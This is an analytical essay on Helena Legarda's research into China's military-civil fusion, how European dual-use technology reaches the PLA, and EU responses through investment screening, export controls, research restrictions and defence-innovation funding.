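# Helena Legarda on Europe's response to Chinese military technology and the US–China technology rivalry

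## Who is Helena Legarda, and what does she think Europe is facing?

Helena Legarda studies China's defence and foreign policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. She has a bachelor's degree in Chinese Studies from Oxford and a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School, and studied Chinese at Peking University. Before joining MERICS, she worked at the European Union's delegation to China and at China Policy, an advisory firm in Beijing, according to her MERICS staff profile, *Helena Legarda*. By July 2017 she was publishing at the institute, where she and four others wrote *China's Emergence as a Global Security Actor* (Huotari, Gaspers and colleagues, 2017), a paper on European strategy. She now heads the foreign relations programme, according to the Delphi Forum's *Helena Legarda* page for an April 2026 conference. Much of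 her writing since 2022 has dealt with the Indo-Pacific, including a September 2024 comment on the German navy in the Taiwan Strait, listed on MERICS's *Indo-Pacific* page.

Her fullest account of the technology problem is *Emerging technology dominance*, a report she wrote with Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. Nouwens and Legarda (2018) argue that China concentrates its money, companies and universities on technologies that serve both its economy and its armed forces. They say Europe has considerable resources of its own but leaves them scattered among national governments.

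### Three ideas behind the argument

Dual-use technology means goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. A diesel engine can power a ferry or a frigate, and a navigation satellite can guide a lorry or a missile. Nouwens and Legarda focus on newer technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI) and automation, which have mainly civilian applications but are increasingly relevant to war, so a government that protects only its arms factories will miss most of them.

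Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research and industry so that its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can draw on both. Nouwens and Legarda call it civil–military integration. Under Xi Jinping, the state lowered the barriers that had kept private companies out of defence work, and in 2017 the Communist Party created a central commission to oversee the effort. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) describes a broader successor called national strategic integration, which ties together the most strategic parts of China's economic, technological, military and security systems.

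The EU makes trade rules for all its member states, but the member states keep the final say on national security, and dual-use technology falls under both. For instance, EU law lists goods that need an export licence, while national authorities decide whether to grant one. Nouwens and Legarda found a similar split in policies for promoting technology. The EU published broad ambitions for AI and cyber defence and left national governments to carry them out, with widely varying results. Those governments regarded the technologies as strategic and did not want EU institutions regulating them. One EU strategy, for what the EU calls key enabling technologies, was meant to align public spending across countries but did not propose increasing it.

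### How China pools its resources

The 2018 argument starts with the party's industrial plans for particular sectors, to which national and local authorities attach targets. The main example is Made in China 2025, which covers ten sectors from robotics to biotechnology. The accompanying targets were for Chinese industrial robots to take half of the domestic market by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

The Chinese state backs its targets with money. Nouwens and Legarda cite an estimate from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that Beijing had announced 1.7 trillion renminbi (about $250 billion) since 2014 for strategic sectors and for acquiring foreign technology and expertise. At least 21 cities and five provinces also pledged a combined $6 billion in robotics subsidies. State-owned banks give favourable terms to companies chosen as "national champions", such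 as Baidu and Tencent.

China then protects its home market to secure customers for these companies. Public buyers favour domestic suppliers, and standards specific to China make it more expensive for foreign firms to enter the market. In cloud computing and autonomous systems, security rules keep foreign firms out unless they form joint ventures with Chinese ones. Foreign know-how reaches China through these ventures, as well as through takeovers, recruitment of scientists and espionage.

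Military-civil fusion transfers the results to the military. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group launched what was then the world's largest swarm of fixed-wing drones, using commercial models from a private company, Skywalker Technology. A year later a private explosives company, Guangdong Hongda Blasting, exhibited a supersonic cruise missile at China's main air show. Nouwens and Legarda consider the missile a significant undertaking for a firm that had made basic ordnance.

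This chain explains how China could overtake Europe, but it does not establish that China has done so. Governments miss targets and waste subsidies, and much of the 2018 evidence consists of plans for dates that were still in the future. The claim that China has overtaken Europe therefore depends mainly on the survey of six fields in the middle of the report.

### What the survey found

Nouwens and Legarda make a strong case that civilian and military work are hard to tell apart in China's space programme. The Yaogan satellites are officially for civilian earth observation, but are reportedly military imaging satellites that the PLA owns and runs. A spacecraft launched in 2016 to clear debris with a robotic arm might also be able to interfere with another country's satellites. China had already destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 weapons test. Nouwens and Legarda also expected China's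 Beidou navigation system to surpass Europe's Galileo "very soon" in coverage and functionality.

Cyber capabilities are harder to judge, as the authors admit, because victims often cannot prove who attacked them. They infer Chinese skill from thefts that came to light, including the 2018 loss of a US Navy contractor's data on undersea warfare. These thefts are evidence only of skill at breaking into networks. Chinese writings suggested that China still considered itself behind the United States at defending them.

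Automated systems were China's clearest commercial success. China made 70% of the world's commercial drones. Between 2008 and 2017 it sold 68 strike-capable drones, while the United States sold 62 Reapers and Predators and Israel sold 56 Hermes and Heron TPs. But most of the drones China sold were older models, and according to the paper, China served the lower end of the market and the United States the upper end, with Europe buying American. The PLA used drones for reconnaissance and surveillance but had not yet used them directly in combat.

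The robotics findings are the least convincing. They are based on a target of more than 50% of the global market by 2020 and on two estimates of the number of companies, over 800 directly making robots in March 2017 and over 6,500 companies by the end of that year. The estimates presumably cover different things, since an industry is very unlikely to grow eightfold in nine months. The military part is largely a forecast that robots will take over soldiers' routine tasks.

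China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan in July 2017, and the industry ministry followed in December with a three-year action plan. China aimed to overtake the West in AI by 2025 and to lead the world by 2030, with AI and related industries worth 11 trillion renminbi ($1.6 trillion). The government assigned work to particular companies. Baidu, as a member of the "AI national team", was to build an open platform for autonomous driving that smaller firms could use.

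Nouwens and Legarda judged China "already well-placed" to reach these goals, mainly because of its capital and data. Chinese companies received 48% of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017, and China's AI industry attracted 60% of global AI funding between 2013 and 2018. To illustrate China's advantage in data, they compared its 1.4 billion mobile phone users with 427 million in the United States. They expected military uses of AI to include drone swarms, missiles and cyberattacks, and above all what Chinese strategists call system-of-systems warfare, in which networks of sensors, weapons and command posts operate as a whole in combat. They quoted two Chinese writers who expected "brain supremacy", the ability to disrupt an enemy's thinking, to replace control of land, sea or air.

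The 48% figure is out of date. It covers one year's investment in young companies, before chatbots came to dominate the field, and investment is only a rough guide to ability. In late 2026, Chinese developers make the strongest AI models that anyone can download and run, but they trail the best American systems by some months. That is closer to "catching up" than to the leadership China wanted by 2025, though Legarda's worry about Europe still applies.

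Evidence on military use has improved much since 2018. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has studied 2,857 award notices for AI-related Chinese defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Its researchers Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul argue in *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025) that China is rapidly turning civilian innovation into military capability, notably in AI and autonomous systems. The PLA draws on private companies and civilian universities to do this, according to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, where McFaul calls "the sheer ambition of what they're trying to do" surprising. The contracts show what the PLA has ordered, but they are a poor guide to how well any of it would work in a war, and corruption in military purchasing adds to the doubt. War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication,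 reports that the next phase of Chinese military reform, which follows high-profile purges, pairs deeper fusion with tighter control of procurement.

### Does China have a clear advantage?

The 2018 diagnosis goes too far on quantum technology, the remaining field in the survey. In their chapter on China's progress, Nouwens and Legarda list as achievements a quantum communications network between Beijing and Shanghai, which was not yet fully operational, and the first quantum satellite, launched in August 2016. They add that military use had not materialised and that progress "should not be overstated". But a few pages later, comparing China with Europe, they write that Chinese advances in quantum computing "seem to be unmatched worldwide".

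These statements make somewhat different claims, since a country could lead in quantum computing before any army had a use for it. The achievements in the quantum chapter, however, are in communications. On computing, the chapter describes plans, funding and new laboratories, but no result that would support a claim of world leadership. Legarda seems to have softened the point soon afterwards. In *Helena Legarda*, a 2019 interview with Illing for The New Federalist, she repeated the comparison with Europe almost word for word but called the quantum computing advances only "quite remarkable".

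The report as a whole relies more on a less precise claim, that China is "either catching up to, or surpassing" Europe in most of the six fields, including cyber. Two pages later, it says Europe still has a competitive advantage in some sectors, "such as robotics and cyber security". Both can be true, because a country that is catching up is still behind. But the report mostly does not separate the fields where China is catching up from those where it is surpassing Europe, which a European minister would want to know.

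The broadest claim is that China has "a clear advantage" in the pursuit of technological dominance, and Legarda repeated that phrase in the 2019 interview. The authors attribute this advantage to China's political system, since a one-party state can mobilise government, industry and society together. They say that China's major technology companies were quick to embrace fusion, and contrast them with Google, which pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme using AI to interpret images and video, after its employees and the public objected.

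One company leaving one programme is weak evidence for a comparison of whole systems. Nouwens and Legarda do not measure how much each country's armed forces draw on civilian firms, which would be a proper test. They also concede that state-owned enterprises still dominated Chinese defence and that bringing private firms together with them "remains a challenge", which fits poorly with the quick embrace.

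Later research suggests the concession was closer to the truth. In *Modernizing a giant*, Dupont-Sinhsattanak (2025) combined financial data from listed Chinese companies with case studies to study how fusion affected innovation in the defence industry. Fusion pushed state-owned enterprises to become more efficient and return to their core businesses, and private firms gradually entered the sector. But the state enterprises kept larger subsidies and better connections to the national research system. Private companies mostly supply the big conglomerates, which remain the only companies able to assemble advanced weapons. The policy works, but the state's favouritism towards its own enterprises helps to limit it. The study covers only China, so it cannot show whether Europe or the United States does better.

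Other specialists rate fusion more highly, though they do not call it smooth. In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, her testimony to the US–China commission, Kania (2023) thought fusion unlikely to produce the seamless integration the party wants but still considered it a "critical enabler" of China's effort to overtake the United States. Lee (2025), a US officer writing for the Marine Corps University Press, concludes in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* that it has accelerated the PLA's modernisation. China's leaders do not treat the work as finished. In *Back to the Future*, Cheung (2025) lists tight integration of the civilian and defence economies among the goals of a militarisation drive that he expects to speed up over the next decade.

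On this evidence, Legarda is right that fusion strengthens the PLA and that Europe has no equivalent way to concentrate effort. The "clear advantage" is less certain because it depends on the Chinese state's power to direct resources, and Dupont-Sinhsattanak's findings suggest that the state directs money towards incumbents and away from the private firms that fusion was supposed to bring in.

### Competition from Chinese weapons

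Technology that strengthens the PLA can also be sold abroad. In *China's arms industry is increasingly global* (Legarda and Gunter, 2024), Jacob Gunter profiled Norinco, a maker of land equipment, and Legarda analysed China's arms exports as a whole. Between 2019 and 2023, China supplied 5.8% of the world's arms exports, making it the fourth-largest exporter after the United States, France and Russia. It sold arms to about 40 countries.

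Legarda attributes the appeal of Chinese weapons in developing countries mainly to low prices and loose conditions. The weapons cost less than Western equivalents and often come with flexible payment terms. Sellers give little weight to a buyer's human rights record and reportedly do not ask for end-user certificates, the documents meant to stop weapons being passed on. China also does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Missile Technology Control Regime, two international agreements that restrain arms and missile sales, so its companies can offer some armed drones that European and American firms may not export. However, Beijing reserves its best equipment, such as the J-20 stealth fighter, for the PLA.

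The effect on European arms makers depends on the region. China has overtaken Russia as the top supplier to Sub-Saharan Africa, and its share is growing quickly in South and Southeast Asia, partly because Russian exports collapsed after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. American and European suppliers still dominate in the Middle East and the Americas. Legarda advised governments and companies to learn more about this competition but not to overstate it. Her tone was more guarded than that of the 2018 report.

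Newer figures support her caution. China was the world's fifth-largest arms exporter in 2021–25, with 5.6% of global exports, barely above its 5.5% share in 2016–20, according to Takshashila Institution's *New Trends in Arms Transfers* (2026), which draws on data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The volume of its exports rose by 11%, but the whole market grew by 9.2%. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026), China may be unable to break into the mainstream market even with low prices and advanced technology, because it has a narrow group of existing clients and its weapons have seen little modern combat. European manufacturers are therefore most exposed where a buyer cares mainly about cost, or wants something that European export rules forbid them to sell.

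## How does European technology reach China's military, and what would she restrict?

Most of the technology transfers that Nouwens and Legarda describe were legal. In their account, China has come to see Europe as a "technology piggybank". Chinese firms buy European companies, import European parts and join European research projects, and Chinese hackers steal data. Nouwens and Legarda propose a protective measure for each route. Their evidence that the technology ended up with China's military comes mostly from press reports, and in some cases they offer none.

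### Buying companies

In 2008 a Chinese railway company, Zhuzhou CRRC Times Electric, bought Dynex Semiconductor, a British maker of high-power chips. The chips were reportedly fundamental to developing aircraft-launching electromagnetic catapults for the PLA Navy's new carrier.

Ten years later, only 12 member states had investment screening, which lets a government review foreign purchases and block them or attach conditions. They differed on which deals to review and which technologies counted as sensitive. The EU was about to add a common mechanism, but mainly to help governments share information. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could give an opinion on a purchase, but the government concerned could ignore it. Nouwens and Legarda called this "deeply problematic" and wanted stronger screening at EU level. If the member states could not agree on that, they wanted a group of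 willing governments to coordinate stricter rules, let others join over time and attract them with EU money for dual-use research.

Binding EU screening would have stopped the Dynex sale only if someone in 2008 had foreseen a naval use for chips bought by a railway company. The British government seems to have seen little danger even afterwards. It gave Dynex £3 million in support over the following years, according to UKTN's *UK government gives £3m to Chinese-owned microchip firm based in Lincoln* (2023). In October 2022 the Pentagon blacklisted the parent group, CRRC, as a "Chinese military company".

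The best-known takeover is weaker evidence that European technology reaches the PLA. In 2016 the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought Kuka, Germany's most famous robotics company. Nouwens and Legarda report that Kuka's partners in the German car industry worried about keeping research centres in China, but they do not show that any of Kuka's technology reached the military. An EU body with a veto could have stopped the sale if it had been willing to treat a maker of factory robots as a security matter. The sale mattered mainly because it led Germany to tighten its takeover rules and several governments to start calling for EU screening.

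Germany soon used its new powers. In 2018 Yantai Taihai, a Chinese company, tried to buy Leifeld Metal Spinning, whose machines shape high-specification metals for the aerospace industry. Leifeld's majority shareholder announced on 1 August that Yantai had dropped its bid, shortly before news emerged that the cabinet had authorised a veto, according to DW's *Chinese takeover of Leifeld collapses* (2018). Nouwens and Legarda say that the German government blocked the purchase, but Yantai withdrew before Berlin issued a prohibition. The prohibition would have been Berlin's first of this kind, according to the law firm Freshfields in *German foreign investment authority takes off the gloves* (2020). Popławski (2018), in *Germany*, attributed the cabinet's decision to Yantai's links with the nuclear sector, which could serve military as well as civilian ends.

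The threat of a veto under national law was enough to stop the Leifeld takeover. That is stronger evidence for screening in every member state than for giving Brussels the final say.

### What the EU's screening laws changed

The EU's first screening regulation, adopted in 2019, was the information-sharing arrangement that Nouwens and Legarda had criticised. It encouraged member states to screen foreign investment but did not require them to. By the time the EU agreed its latest reform, 26 of the 27 had a screening law in force and Cyprus was about to follow, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*.

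The replacement, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), applies from 17 January 2028 and requires every member state to have a screening system. Foreign buyers will need approval before completing the purchase of a company that makes military equipment or listed dual-use goods, or that works on semiconductors, quantum technology or certain kinds of AI. The rules also cover foreign investors that buy through a subsidiary inside the EU. When a foreign government controls the buyer, the country reviewing such a purchase must notify the Commission and the other member states.

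This law would treat the 2008 and 2016 takeovers differently. Its list of semiconductor technologies includes power semiconductors, so the sale of a company like Dynex would need approval, though the law would not cover Dynex itself, which is in Lincoln, because Britain has left the EU. The law does not list robotics, so it would require Germany to review a sale like Kuka's only if the company also made listed dual-use goods or worked on the specified AI technologies. Member states may add sectors of their own.

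Nouwens and Legarda's main complaint still applies. The country where the target company is based makes the decision. It must consider the Commission's opinion and explain any disagreement, but it does not have to follow that opinion. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) notes that the EU still has no screening authority of its own. The European Parliament had wanted to give the Commission the power to decide cases affecting more than one member state, but the Council, which represents national governments, kept control exclusively national.

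However, the new law improves on their fallback proposal, a club of willing states, which would have let investors enter through the other countries. The regulation's preamble describes how investors used countries without screening as a "gateway into the internal market". The law addresses that problem directly by setting a legal minimum for all 27 member states.

The law does not require prior approval for new facilities that a foreign company builds from scratch. This exemption could matter for technology transfer, because a company that hires European engineers for its own research centres may not need to buy the firms they worked for. By mid-2012 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei ran ten research centres in the EU and employed more than 780 research staff in Europe, according to *Beyond the Arms Embargo* (Brauner, 2013).

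### How export licensing works

A company that wants to send goods or knowledge out of the EU checks the control list, an annex to the EU's dual-use regulation. Its ten categories cover items that governments have agreed to control under international arrangements on missiles, nuclear supplies, chemical weapons and other technologies. If the item is listed, the company applies for a licence from its national authority, which in Germany is the Federal Office of Economics and Export Control. Each authority interprets the EU guidelines for itself, which Brauner warns could lead to "license shopping", with exporters seeking out the most lenient country.

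Under a catch-all rule, goods that are not on the list still need a licence if they are intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for military goods that were exported without permission, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but in practice the embargo provision does not settle whether a civilian engine bound for a Chinese warship needs a licence. Nouwens and Legarda give the wrong reason for this.

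The catch-all rule does not reach China because of the legal form of the arms embargo. As Brauner explains, the embargo consists of a phrase in a declaration that European leaders adopted in Madrid on 27 June 1989, after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. The declaration predates the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU, so it lacks the legal form that the rule requires. Nouwens and Legarda instead attribute the gap to the EU's 1998 Code of Conduct on Arms Exports, which they say was a political decision rather than a formal act of the Council and predates Maastricht. They seem to have confused the two documents. Governments signed the treaty in 1992, six years before the Code, which was a set of general criteria for arms exports to any country. The Council made an updated version of the Code legally binding in December 2008, ten years before Nouwens and Legarda published their report.

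Nouwens and Legarda were right that the rule missed China, but the correct explanation calls for a different fix. The problem is the embargo itself, and rewriting the licensing rules would not necessarily solve it. Governments could adopt the embargo again in binding form, though Nouwens and Legarda do not suggest this, and Brauner reports that the EU had been unable to lift the embargo or revise its legal form.

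### The diesel engines

Because the embargo is not binding EU law, each country has its own version. According to Brauner, Sweden prohibited all arms exports to China, while France allowed "non-lethal systems" such as naval electronics and radar. Germany allowed only diesel engines for naval vessels.

This exception affects Nouwens and Legarda's main export case, marine diesel engines. Chinese factories build civilian models under licence from the German company MTU Friedrichshafen, and these reportedly power the PLA Navy's Song-class attack submarines. The navy's Jiangkai I and II frigates use engines from S.E.M.T. Pielstick, a French subsidiary of Germany's MAN Diesel & Turbo. Nouwens and Legarda describe the engines as sensitive goods that reached China "despite export controls", but Germany's reading of the embargo allowed exports of this kind.

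They propose that the EU and its member states revise and strengthen their controls. Governments should publicly block exports of European dual-use technology that Beijing is seeking for military modernisation. They also want a common understanding of "dual-use" with like-minded countries, developed with help from industry and researchers.

A shared definition would have done little about the engines, since an engine in a submarine plainly has a military use. Blocking such exports could have stopped new deliveries, but Germany would have had to give up its exception. It would also have come late, because German companies had already supplied MTU engines for Chinese destroyers and submarines in the 1980s, before the embargo and with American acquiescence. Licensed production then gave China the means to make more.

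Outsiders could not easily see how much else was getting through, because member states had to report the licences they refused but not those they granted. Officials told Brauner that governments refused fewer than 10% of applications to export dual-use goods to China. He could not establish whether this was because European governments were open to such exports or because Chinese buyers avoided requests that might raise suspicion.

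### What changed in 2021

A revised dual-use regulation entered into force on 9 September 2021, according to European Sources Online. It requires a licence for surveillance technology that a buyer is likely to use for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) explains that the regulation also extends controls on brokers, who arrange sales, to deals in listed goods intended for military use in an embargoed country.

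The revision does not appear to have closed the China gap. Under the definition reproduced by EU Monitor, an EU arms embargo counts only if the Council imposed it through a decision or a common position, and the Madrid declaration is neither. Rebecca Arcesati, Legarda's colleague at MERICS, still described the embargo as non-binding in a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, writing that each capital "interprets it as it pleases".

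Governments have made more use of their power to control additional items nationally. Spain introduced controls on quantum computing and other emerging technologies in 2023, and France followed in February 2024. Arcesati pointed out that acting separately has limits, because French restrictions on quantum exports achieve little if China can use German equipment to make chips for quantum computers. The European Commission has also updated the common list since Nouwens and Legarda called it out of date. The latest amendment cited here is its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) of 8 September 2025.

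### Research partnerships

China joined Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation programme, in 2003 and contributed €200 million. The EU barred it from the project in 2007. By then China had gained access to information about Galileo, some of it dual-use, and reportedly used it in its own Beidou system.

For research, Nouwens and Legarda want the EU to name the fields that are too sensitive to share and to limit or close access to them. They also want agreements with Chinese partners in other fields to set clear terms for sharing data and owning patents. A list of sensitive fields would probably not have protected Galileo. The EU accepted China as a partner in the project in the same year that the two sides declared a "comprehensive strategic partnership", and it would probably not have put satellite navigation on such a list then. Strict terms on data might have limited the loss.

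The quantum satellite differs from the other cases because Europe had the first chance to build it. The Austrian physicist Anton Zeilinger proposed it to the European Space Agency, which by his account moved so slowly that it never reached a decision. He then worked with a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences led by Pan Jianwei, whose doctorate he had supervised, and China launched the satellite in 2016. Nouwens and Legarda call this a "clear case" of cooperation that produced systems later used by the PLA. That contradicts their own quantum chapter, where they say military use had not yet materialised.

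A ban on quantum cooperation might have kept the Austrians out of the project, but it would not have given Europe a satellite or undone what Pan had already learned. Faster European funding would have been a better remedy, and Nouwens and Legarda ask for a dedicated EU fund for dual-use research, partly because existing programmes are slow.

France already had something close to their list of protected fields. A November 2011 decree requires anyone working in one of 38 protected sectors to have a security clearance, and doctoral students who want to work in a restricted area to supply detailed background material. Brauner found no other member state with such a law.

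Nouwens and Legarda would keep European universities open to foreign students and encourage joint work with China on climate change, ageing and space exploration wherever security is not at risk. Space is an odd choice, given their argument that China develops military capabilities under cover of its civilian space programme.

Legarda's MERICS colleagues Junusova and Hmaidi later explained why such choices are difficult, using the example of earth observation satellites (*Europe's research dilemma*, 2026). These satellites help scientists find sources of emissions and monitor permafrost, but they can also track ships and vehicles. A ban on the whole field would end useful climate research, while leaving it open could help the PLA.

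Junusova and Hmaidi argue that checking the partner institution alone cannot separate low-risk projects from high-risk ones, because most Chinese research organisations have ties to the military or the state security apparatus. They recommend examining each project, including the technology and the partner, and admit that this will be expensive and unwelcome for universities with strained budgets.

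This is a serious objection to using only a list of fields, but the two approaches can work together. A short list of forbidden subjects would spare universities from reviewing projects they would have to refuse anyway, and universities could review projects individually in fields such as earth observation. The data and patent terms that Nouwens and Legarda propose would also have to be set project by project.

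The EU's approach so far has been blunter. In February 2026 the Commission excluded Chinese research organisations from direct funding under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Chinese partners can still join some projects if the Chinese state pays for their part, as it does in BioClima, a climate and biodiversity project launched in 2025. The exclusion also doesn't cover most public research money in the EU. Horizon Europe has about €94 billion to spend over seven years, while national research budgets across the EU came to €128 billion in 2024 alone.

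### Theft and forced transfer

Screening and licensing cannot stop theft. In November 2017 the United States charged three Chinese nationals with hacking the German engineering company Siemens and two other firms. Nouwens and Legarda repeat rumours that China was interested in Siemens's research on guidance and navigation. They also cite an estimate that cyber espionage from all countries, not just China, would cost Europe up to €60 billion in economic growth in 2018.

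Nouwens and Legarda propose improving cyber defences through training, closer cooperation between governments and companies, and more knowledge of which Chinese bodies carry out attacks on Europe. These aims are sensible, but the proposal is the least specific of the four. They do not explain how the hackers got into Siemens or which defence would have kept them out, so readers cannot judge whether the proposal would have worked.

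Stronger networks in Europe would also do little to protect information that companies hold in China. China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires foreign companies operating there to store data on Chinese servers and submit to government inspections. In 2020 almost one in three EU companies said they had no choice but to hand technology over to China, according to *The power of control*, a 2023 study from the European Council on Foreign Relations. Nouwens and Legarda include joint ventures among China's methods, but none of their four measures deals with them directly. Export controls can help only where transferring the know-how requires a licence.

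### Can Europe police civilian technology, and at what price?

ECFR notes that advanced chips go mainly into commercial products, yet Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles depend heavily on Western semiconductors. Knowledge is even harder to control because people can share it in an email, a phone call or a conference paper. In a case from outside Europe, Pratt & Whitney Canada pleaded guilty in 2012 to breaking US export law by sending China modified software for testing China's Z-10 military helicopter. The helicopter's engines were commercial models that the company had exported legally.

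One answer is to restrict exports by buyer as well as by product. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that it considers a security concern, and the EU has no equivalent. Nouwens and Legarda take a similar approach when they ask governments to find out which Chinese actors and policies are behind military modernisation and to block exports on that basis. CSET's work on defence contracts suggests that public records can identify some of the PLA's suppliers. But Arcesati warns that China has become more secretive about its science and technology to get around foreign controls. She wants an EU office for technology assessment, so that Europe depends less on American intelligence. Better information would help governments identify more military buyers, though not nearly all of them.

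Controls also cost sales. If Europe refuses to sell a product that others make, a competitor can take the order and China still gets the technology. ECFR describes how American controls become less effective over time as foreign firms replace American suppliers. Much European trade is at stake. EU exports to China roughly doubled from €71 billion in 2007 to €144 billion in 2012, and machinery and transport equipment made up more than half of the 2012 total. Nouwens and Legarda recognise that countries dependent on this trade have strong reasons to keep it open. They would coordinate controls with partners outside the EU, which helps only if those partners make the same products and agree to stop selling them.

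Companies can still export under a licence requirement, however, and the refusal rate that officials gave Brauner suggests that most applications succeed. Failing to act early can also cost European companies money. In October 2025 the Dutch government used emergency powers to take control of Nexperia, a chipmaker, from its Chinese parent. Beijing responded by blocking chip shipments from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and European car companies had to cut or suspend production. Arcesati (2026), in *EU*, concludes from this that screening needs to be robust and consistent. Nexperia is better evidence for reviewing takeovers early than for restricting exports, where the objection about lost sales has more force. Nouwens and Legarda do not estimate how much their export proposals would cost.

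## Where should Europe stand between the United States and China?

Controls alone could not have given Europe the quantum satellite, and Nouwens and Legarda propose building up European technology as well as protecting it. In her later work, Legarda considers how far Europe should rely on the United States in dealing with China, a wider question that she and Nouwens left open.

### Building technology at home

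Nouwens and Legarda want the EU to lead an assessment of the technologies that Europe's economies, industries and armed forces will need. The results would guide spending and protection, and help governments avoid duplicating one another's work.

Nouwens and Legarda also want an EU-wide fund for dual-use research. In 2018 companies could apply to the Horizon 2020 research programme, the EU's structural funds or the new European Defence Fund. None of these specialised in dual-use technology, and the procedures were often slow enough to deter applicants. They also suggest tax breaks and large government-led projects, citing the Apollo and Manhattan projects as models.

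The education proposals start in secondary school and include more internships and apprenticeships in technical fields. Research centres in the EU and like-minded countries would exchange staff under a scheme similar to Erasmus, the EU's student exchange programme.

Part of this case is unrelated to China, because a continent with fewer workers needs automation regardless of what Beijing does. Nouwens and Legarda cite a projection that, for every 100 Europeans of working age, the number too young or too old to work will rise from about 54 in 2017 to 80 in 2080. They also cite a McKinsey estimate that machines could soon do half of European workers' tasks.

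The examples of past success are less persuasive. Nouwens and Legarda recommend Airbus, the European Space Agency (ESA) and Galileo as models for future projects, but the ESA was too slow for Zeilinger, and they themselves expected Galileo to fall behind Beidou. They do not explain why Airbus, the remaining example, worked.

### How far the EU has met the request

The EU has since met part of the request for funding. In December 2025 the Council adopted a law that amends five EU programmes to encourage defence investment, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts interinstitutional agreement on 'mini-omnibus for defence'* (2025) reported. One is Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, which had funded only civilian work. The law opened Horizon Europe's Accelerator, a scheme for innovations with breakthrough potential, to dual-use and defence projects.

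The change took effect on 17 June 2026, according to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence*. The European Innovation Council, which runs the Accelerator, also launched a €100 million scheme to invest in defence start-ups. Smaller companies with dual-use products can now seek up to €2.5 million in grants and €30 million in equity, as The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development* explains. Eligible fields include AI, quantum computing and robotics, three of the six in the 2018 survey.

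A company whose navigation system suits both ferries and frigates can therefore apply for this money without concealing the military use. But the Accelerator is a general innovation fund, and the new scheme is for defence start-ups, so neither is quite the dedicated dual-use fund that Nouwens and Legarda requested. The new scheme is also small. It could pay for three investments of €30 million, whereas Chinese cities and provinces had pledged $6 billion for robotics alone by 2018.

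It is unclear whether applicants will get faster decisions. Science|Business' *EU Parliament and governments agree to open defence innovation funding to Ukraine* reports that the Commission proposed the law in April 2025, so companies waited 14 months for the rules to change. That wait is weak evidence of how quickly the EU will handle their applications.

The EU has made less progress on the assessment. In December 2025 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published a paper on economic security that lists high-risk areas that need urgent action. Chinese technology features prominently in all of them, according to a 2026 report by MERICS. Such a list shows governments where Europe is exposed, but Nouwens and Legarda wanted to start from Europe's own goals and work out which technologies would serve them.

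### Is Europe in a race?

Much of Nouwens and Legarda's report is at odds with their claim that the contest is "neither a technological race nor a zero-sum game". They say that Europe has reasons "to stay ahead of the game" and to "keep up with China", and complain that EU funding is too small to compete with Chinese spending. They also warn that Chinese dominance would change the global strategic balance. The two projects they hold up as models were also races, since the United States built the atomic bomb for fear that Germany would build one first and went to the moon to beat the Soviet Union.

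The "not zero-sum" claim works reasonably well for civilian technology. A cheaper Chinese care robot could help an ageing Europe, and both sides gain from better climate research. Military strength, however, is relative. If Chinese submarines become harder to detect, European navies are worse off even though their own ships have not changed. Export controls make sense only if military strength is relative, so Nouwens and Legarda cannot consistently apply "not zero-sum" to military technology.

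Their statement is more useful as advice on how to choose projects. Europe should base the choice on its own needs, such as automation, and not on what China has announced. But this doesn't help a minister decide when Europe has fallen too far behind China, which is one reason the missing assessment matters.

They reject copying China or the United States mainly on practical grounds. The EU and its member states divide responsibilities in a way that neither country does, so a system designed for either one would not work well in the EU. This objection applies more strongly to the Chinese model, which depends on one-party rule, than to the American one, because American companies, like European ones, can refuse military work, as Google did with Project Maven.

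Nouwens and Legarda tell the EU to take inspiration from Chinese and American funding, and they welcome the Joint European Disruptive Initiative, a non-governmental group modelled on the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. They support borrowing individual tools like these, but oppose importing a whole system before Europeans have agreed on what kind of power the EU should be in ten, 20 or 30 years.

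### Matching policy to power

In *Engaging in effective geopolitical competition*, her 2020 chapter for a MERICS paper on Europe's China policy, Legarda approaches this question by comparing Europe's strength with China's in each region and setting Europe's aims accordingly. The EU was then seeking more strategic autonomy, the ability to act on its own interests without depending on another power. The chapter focuses much more on regions than on technology, which comes up mainly in passing remarks on armed drones, surveillance equipment and the Beidou satellites.

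Europe is strongest in the Western Balkans, where it is the largest investor and most countries want to join the EU. China has invested less but won considerable influence with local elites, partly because the EU has advertised itself poorly and not kept its promises on enlargement. Legarda wants the EU to contain the most harmful Chinese activities, such as unsustainable infrastructure projects and encouragement of authoritarian government. It should offer a more credible path to membership, make European finance easier to obtain and help governments examine Chinese loans before they sign.

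In the Middle East and North Africa, where Europe has less power, she recommends that it work with China against piracy, on UN peacekeeping and on infrastructure that meets European standards, but resist Chinese exports of restricted weapons and surveillance technology to authoritarian governments. It should do this mainly by persuading countries in the region that these deals would harm their relations with the EU.

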